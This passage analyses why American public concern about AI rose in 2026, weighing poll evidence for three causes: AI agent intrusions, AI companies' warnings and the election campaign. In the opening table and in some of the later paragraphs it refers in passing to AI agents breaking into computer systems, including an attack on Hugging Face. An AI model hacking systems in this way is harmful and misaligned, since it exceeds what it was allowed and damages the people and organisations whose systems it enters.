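| Possible cause | When concern should rise | Where it should rise most | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions by AI agents | From mid-July | Hacking and loss of control, in both parties | In October, majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking |
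| Warnings from AI companies | From mid-September | People who followed the warnings | Negative views of AI rose by 3 points from August to September |
| Election campaign | From late summer | One party more than the other | Concern about extinction rose among liberals but not conservatives |

The evidence on how the intrusions affected public concern comes from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than the 65 percent who saw a high risk of many job losses. A third saw a high risk of human extinction. One would expect hacking to be prominent after a summer of AI break-ins, but a single poll cannot show that concern rose, and people worried about cybercrime before AI agents existed.

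A risk can be high without being likely, so that third isn't directly comparable with the 27 percent of voters in the poll reported by Jain who said in late May and early June that extinction was likely. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 20 percent might reasonably call the risk high and still say that extinction probably won't happen.

The company warnings reached people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36 percent in August. With 1,277 respondents and a similar number in August, that 3-point change is within the margin of error of about 4 points. If the increase is real, its timing fits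 the warnings better than the first intrusions, which were already public by August.

The election best explains the division between liberals and conservatives. In the Clearer Thinking study of October 2025, political views did not predict overall concern about AI. By September 2026 President Trump was dismissing the idea of an AI catastrophe, and YouGov found that 53 percent of Democrats but 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. People often take their view of an unfamiliar danger from politicians they trust, as Mildenberger and Leiserowitz concluded about climate change. The division was not complete. The Straits Times notes that both the progressive senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon wanted federal action on AI, and in the Politico poll 17 percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

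The three causes also influenced one another. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for his warning, and politicians argued about both. A national September poll measures their combined effect, so separating them would require interviewing the same people in June, August and September.

There is little sign, however, that the intrusions displaced concern about catastrophe. Far more liberals worried about extinction in 2026 than in 2023, while the number of worried conservatives stayed about the same. The intrusions may have strengthened concern among people already inclined to believe the warnings, while others saw a serious security failure but drew no conclusion about extinction.
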